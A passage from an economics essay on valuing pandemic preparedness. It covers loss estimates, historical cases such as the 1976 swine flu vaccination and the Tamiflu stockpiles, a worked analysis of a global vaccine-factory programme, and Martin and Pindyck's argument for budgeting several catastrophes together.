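The upper limit on pandemic intensity matters because the distribution has a fat tail. Glennerster and colleagues assumed that no pandemic could be more intense than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, 100 million deaths over three years. Without that limit, the yearly loss from deaths rises from $519 billion to $1,283 billion. About 60% of the larger figure comes from pandemics worse than any in the record. Lost output rises only from $112 billion to $118 billion. The formula for output is based on just five epidemics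 (the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid), and under it a doubling of deaths raises the output loss by less than 40%.

The discount rate has a large effect because the $712 billion includes future growth. At today's incomes the expected loss is about $427 billion a year. It grows by 1.6% a year as people get richer, and the yearly figure spreads that growth evenly:

yearly loss = 427 × r / (r − 1.6%)

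The multiplier is 1.67 at a discount rate r of 4% and 5 at 2%. It grows without limit as r falls toward 1.6%, the same problem that the shortcut for the carbon price had.

*The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, an earlier set of slides by Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), estimated a loss of $800 billion a year, four months before the correction to the epidemic paper. Halving the frequency of pandemics halves the loss in their model, but the total fell by only 11% between the two versions, so other inputs must have risen.

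Mongabay's *Preventing the next pandemic is vastly cheaper than reacting to it* (2022) reports a much higher estimate from a team of economists and ecologists, who expect about 3.3 million deaths a year from viruses that jump from animals to people. The $712 billion figure implies about 240,000. The team added up the deaths from every new animal virus that had killed at least ten people since the 1918 flu, then scaled the toll to today's population. If the tally includes the 1918 flu itself, that flu would account for about 1.3 million deaths a year, since a repeat would kill around 137 million people and the tally covers roughly a century. If such a flu came once in 880 years instead, it would add only about 156,000 a year. Most of the disagreement is about whether 1918 was typical of a century or unusual, which one event isn't enough to determine.

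Covid also gives a direct estimate of what avoiding a pandemic is worth to the people who live through it. *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) calculates that people would give up 28% of one year's consumption to avoid the deaths if the virus killed 0.44% of them, and 41% if it killed 0.81%. The second death rate is 84% higher, but the share of consumption is only 46% higher because each additional loss of consumption hurts more. Under the satisfaction formula from Jones's AI model, both shares value a death at about 87 years of consumption. That is about half the value in the AI model, since Covid mostly killed older people.

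These are the sums people would pay for complete protection. If a pandemic like that comes once in 105 years, as Glennerster and colleagues estimate for Covid, complete protection is worth roughly 0.4% of consumption every year. The value of a real budget depends on how much protection it buys.

### Whether preparation reduced Covid deaths

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both later had many Covid deaths. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that countries with better scores did not have noticeably fewer infections or fewer deaths per infection. Infections were lower where people had more trust in government and in each other.

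That finding, which at face value puts pandemics in the no-remedy world, makes prepared countries look worse than they were, because countries that score well tend to be rich, and rich countries have older populations and count their dead more completely. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reworked the comparison in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, using estimates of all excess deaths and adjusting for age. In their analysis, better-prepared countries had fewer deaths.

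The second comparison seems fairer, though a finance ministry can't use either one to work out what another billion dollars would achieve. The scores measure laws, laboratories and plans, and a country can have all of those because it is well governed in general. If trust mattered most, a health budget may not be able to buy it. The comparison is also little help in judging vaccine factories, because every country depended on roughly the same world supply.

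### Three decisions

In early 1976, a flu virus that experts linked to the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Ford asked for enough vaccine for every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people from October to December. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, with about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

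Making the vaccine was a good bet, although people usually remember it as a blunder. The 1918 flu killed about 0.65% of Americans, which would have been 1.4 million people in 1976. At a one-in-1,000 chance of a repeat, the expected toll was 1,400 deaths, so the programme cost about $95,000 per expected death. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, the cost would have been a cheap $190,000 or so per expected death prevented.

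The mistake came later, when officials began vaccinating people in the autumn with no sign that the virus was spreading. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision. A stockpile would have kept most of the protection, and nobody would have risked the side effects until the virus showed signs of spreading.

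After 2005, fear of bird flu led governments to stockpile the antiviral drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. This time the doubt was about how well the remedy worked. In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A 2015 reanalysis in *The Lancet*, partly funded by a grant from the manufacturer, found that among people who had flu, those given the drug had fewer hospital admissions.

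The stockpiles may still have been worth buying, since a drug that prevents even a few percent of deaths in a severe pandemic is valuable. But much of the evidence that could have settled the question was already in the manufacturer's unpublished trial reports, which researchers got in full only in 2013, after years of asking. A government about to spend hundreds of millions could have made access to the reports a condition of the sale and learned more about the uncertain input at almost no cost.

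The third decision was to spend little. A World Bank background paper on pandemic risk quotes the bank's 2008 warning that losing focus on public health and veterinary services was a "frightening" prospect. Money tended to come after a disaster had started. For example, Congress allocated $5.4 billion in emergency funds after the West African Ebola outbreak began. Models of that outbreak showed how much it can matter to learn which measures work.

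At a National Academies session, Martin Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave a reason for this. Flu pandemics can come 10 to 50 years apart, and policymakers respond far more to immediate problems than to one that may be decades off. If a Covid-sized pandemic happens once every 105 years on average, a minister who serves four years has about a 4% chance of needing the preparations while in office. That minister has a personal reason to budget nothing even when the models don't split.

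### One vaccine programme under each rule

Glennerster and colleagues also propose building vaccine factories before the next pandemic, at a cost of $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year. After the Covid virus was detected, it took about two years to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world, and most of the delay came from building up production after approval. The proposed spending would add capacity for 24 billion courses a year, so the world could vaccinate 70% of its people within six months of a new pandemic.

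They compare this with a world that starts building as fast as it can once a pandemic arrives. The programme reaches 70% about seven months sooner. In present value, it prevents $539 billion more harm and costs $35 billion more, for a net gain of $504 billion. The extra cost is below the $60 billion outlay because drug companies would rent the factories between pandemics, which would recover 70% of the cost, and because the world would have less to build in a hurry.

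The calculation assumes an 80% chance that some vaccine works, and that vaccines could prevent only half of the harm that remains after treatments and other measures. It counts only the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid, so it leaves out any later use of the factories.

To apply the rules, suppose either these estimates are right or no large pandemic ever comes. In the second case the programme wastes its building cost and its upkeep of about $4.8 billion a year forever, less the 70% that rent recovers:

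0.3 × (60 + 4.8/0.04) = 54

Glennerster and colleagues also give the gain for a smaller and a larger programme. All figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Spent up front | Net gain if the estimates are right | Loss if no large pandemic comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 705 |
| 30 | 303 | 27 | 402 |
| 60 | 504 | 54 | 201 |
| 113 | 705 | 102 | 102 |

For a ministry that maximises expected value, the best of the four budgets depends on the probability that the estimates are right. It should spend $30 billion if that probability is between 8% and 12%, $60 billion if it is between 12% and 19%, and $113 billion if it is higher. Spending nothing is best only below 8%, which would be a very sceptical view of the estimates.

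Minimax regret gives a budget of $113 billion, but only because the list has no larger option. The three published gains happen to lie almost exactly on the curve from the ministry's example. If cost rises in proportion to size, the harm prevented is about 1,000·(1 − e^(−x/78)). Extending that curve past the published figures gives a best budget of about $240 billion if the estimates are right, and a minimax-regret budget of about $117 billion. The $240 billion figure is probably too high, since Glennerster and colleagues warn that a much bigger programme would run into rising costs and political limits that the model leaves out.

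As in the three worlds, the worst-case rule leads to the largest programme if the only doubt is whether a pandemic will come, but to no spending if the possibilities include a virus that no vaccine can stop.

### A pass-or-fail test

When Glennerster and colleagues changed one input at a time, the $60 billion programme's gain never fell below $288 billion. To make the programme fail by changing a single input, they had to make pandemics 20 times rarer than estimated or cut the share of remaining harm that vaccines can prevent from 50% to 3%.

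Those margins are wide, but Jones's results also looked safe when inputs varied one at a time, and no longer did when two varied together. The next table uses the model's formulas to recalculate the net gain, in billions of dollars, for 16 scenarios in which the danger and the remedy are both weaker than estimated.

| How often large pandemics come | Vaccines prevent 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
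| As estimated | 504 | 234 | 73 | 19 |
| Half as often | 293 | 125 | 24 | −10 |
| A fifth as often | 108 | 30 | −18 | −33 |
| A tenth as often | 32 | −10 | −35 | −43 |

The programme breaks even or better in 10 of the 16 cases. Its benefits still exceed its costs after a tenfold error in either estimate alone, but not after a fivefold error in both. The first row already uses the corrected epidemic record. An adviser who gives weight to the less favourable study of Covid deaths might choose the third column, where the gain is $73 billion in the first row and $24 billion if pandemics come half as often.

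If the ministry tolerates a regret of $50 billion, the programme passes in all 16 futures and spending nothing passes in 10. With a tolerance of $20 billion, the counts are 13 and 7. The programme passes in more futures at both tolerances, and the losses in the bottom right corner are small compared with the gains in the top left. But a list with more rows below a tenth would favour spending nothing.

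### Buying the capacity in stages

The programme is already staged. The first stage is factories that can switch to a new vaccine. The second begins when a new virus arrives, and manufacturers start producing a vaccine before any regulator has approved it. About 70% of vaccine projects fail in trials, so much of that early production would go to waste, but in a pandemic the months saved are worth far more than the wasted production.

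The first stage can also start small, because half the programme brings 60% of the gain. The cheapest part may be keeping existing vaccine production capacity. At its peak the world made 580 million doses of Covid mRNA vaccine a month, and even at that rate, two doses each for 70% of the world would take more than a year and a half. The Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago warned that owners might decommission this capacity. Paying them a yearly fee to keep it would be a small commitment that a government could end in any year. Once a factory has closed and its staff have left, a government would have to pay the building cost again to restore it.

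Companies have little reason to maintain idle vaccine capacity on their own. Covid vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, while one estimate put the social value of the capacity to make one more course a year at $5,800 in early 2021. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite the same gap between price and social value in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* as the reason governments have to step in.

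The terms of the contract matter nearly as much as the size of the budget. Glennerster and colleagues would pay for capacity instead of doses, because a company that has promised doses can deliver them late. They would also encourage the owners to make other vaccines in the factories between pandemics. This would show whether the production lines work, which matters because contamination ruined output at a reserve plant that the United States was counting on during Covid. It would also bring in the rent. Without that rent, the loss in a world without pandemics would be $180 billion, and the probability needed to justify the programme would rise from about 10% to about 30%.

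A ministry that hopes to learn before expanding the programme would learn almost nothing about the danger from a decade without a pandemic. If Covid-sized pandemics come at 1% a year, ten years pass without one 90% of the time, and if they come at half that rate, 95% of the time. Someone who began with even odds on the two rates would end the decade at 51 to 49 in favour of the lower one. A drill can show within a year whether factories can really switch products in a few months, so the trigger for expanding the programme should be a successful drill.

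Pike, Bogich and colleagues (2014), in *Economic optimization of a global strategy to address the pandemic threat*, treated a worldwide policy as a one-time investment that governments can postpone, and asked when they should make it. For policies that limit the damage after a disease has emerged, the answer was within 27 years. *Time* reported the aim as halving the yearly rise in new diseases, at a one-off cost of about $343.7 billion. Pike and colleagues found that preventing diseases from emerging was better value, saving between $344 billion and $361 billion over a century if it started at once.

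Waiting until the end of the 27 years would be risky. If a Covid-sized pandemic occurs on average once in 129 years, the chance of at least one during that wait is about a fifth, and Covid itself arrived after five years. Pike and colleagues urged governments to act quickly despite the 27-year deadline, because agreeing on a worldwide policy takes so long.

### Proposed budgets and actual money

The largest proposals are for prevention. PreventionWeb's *How much should we invest to prevent the next pandemic?* reports a call for $30 billion a year, mainly to reduce tropical deforestation and the wild animal trade. In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention*, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) sharply disagree with plans that only detect and contain outbreaks, because those plans start after people are ill.

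In 2021 an independent panel set up by the G20 governments asked for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding for five years, or $75 billion in total. The vaccine programme alone would cost about $85 billion over those years, and the panel's money also had to pay for disease surveillance and stronger health systems.

Governments have given much less. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank launched in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, raised about $2 billion in its first two years, roughly a fifteenth of the panel's yearly figure. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. By the reasoning of the cost-benefit case, that cut affected the technology that factories can switch most quickly to a new virus.

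Glennerster and colleagues argue that the lack of a worldwide agreement is a weak reason to delay. If the United States alone built enough capacity for its own population, it would gain $61 billion, or $183 a person, compared with waiting for the pandemic. Brazil would gain $15 billion, or $70 a person. A country that prepares also helps others, because it competes less for scarce supplies during the pandemic. Each country therefore has some reason to let its neighbours go first, but the gains from acting alone are large enough that waiting still costs more.

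### Why several catastrophes need one budget

The analysis so far treats pandemics as the only danger. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that governments can go wrong by judging each catastrophe separately, even when every separate judgement is correct.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will both happen later unless society prevents them. Each would halve later consumption, and preventing each one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Satisfaction in each period is −1 divided by consumption, so it falls steeply as people get poorer.

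| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. An analyst who ignored the second catastrophe would find that people would pay only 33% to prevent the first, which is less than it costs, and would recommend doing nothing. An analyst who accounted for the other catastrophe would find that people would pay 40%, because the loss hurts more when they will already be poorer. Applying that figure to each catastrophe in turn, this analyst would recommend preventing both. But people would pay only 60% to prevent both, well short of twice 40%, because paying to prevent the first leaves them poorer when they pay to prevent the second.

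The general rule needs two numbers for each catastrophe i. If w is the largest share of consumption people would give up to prevent it, τ is the share it costs, and η measures how quickly satisfaction falls as people get poorer, then

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the largest value of

(1 + sum of the B's) / (product of the (1 + K)'s)

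Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". Once society has decided to prevent catastrophe 1, it should prevent catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is more than 1 + B₁, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would only require B₂/K₂ to be more than 1.

Their rough figures for real dangers show how much the hurdle can matter. They assume that a "mega-virus" strikes once in 50 years on average and cuts consumption by about a sixth each time, and that preventing it would cost 2% of consumption forever. With η at 4, people would give up 31% of consumption to prevent it, so B is 2.03 and the hurdle for everything else rises to 3.03. Preventing bioterrorism would be worth 7.9% of consumption and would cost 3%, but its ratio of 2.9 is just below the hurdle.

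Tackling the worst danger first and then reconsidering the rest can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which preventing the first is worth far more than it costs, and would be the right choice if society could prevent only one. Preventing all three would be better still, but the best plan is to prevent only the other two. A government therefore has to compare every combination of catastrophes it could prevent. With seven catastrophes there are 128 combinations, which a computer can compare quickly.

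The effect is tiny for small budgets. The vaccine programme's sixty billion dollars is about 0.06% of world output, so a ministry can judge it separately from other projects. But small projects add up. If there were many catastrophes, each worth 2% of consumption to prevent and costing 1.5%, society should prevent 17 of them when η is 2 and only 6 when η is 4. If a country spent 12% of GDP on AI risk, the single budget that fits Jones's original accounting, giving up each further dollar would reduce satisfaction by 29% more than before. The country should then require a higher return from its pandemic spending too.

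The method still needs a good estimate of each danger. Martin and Pindyck's mega-virus comes once in 50 years, while the corrected record puts a pandemic like 1918 at about once in 880. If they have a pandemic like 1918 in mind, and the other figures stay the same, people would pay only 0.9% of consumption to prevent it with η at 2, or 1.3% with η at 4. Prevention costs 2%, so the mega-virus would go from the clearest case in the table to one that society should not pay to prevent. But 2% of world consumption is more than $1 trillion a year, while the $60 billion vaccine programme costs about $7 billion a year when spread out. The programme would prevent only part of the harm, but it is worth funding at a far lower estimate of the danger.
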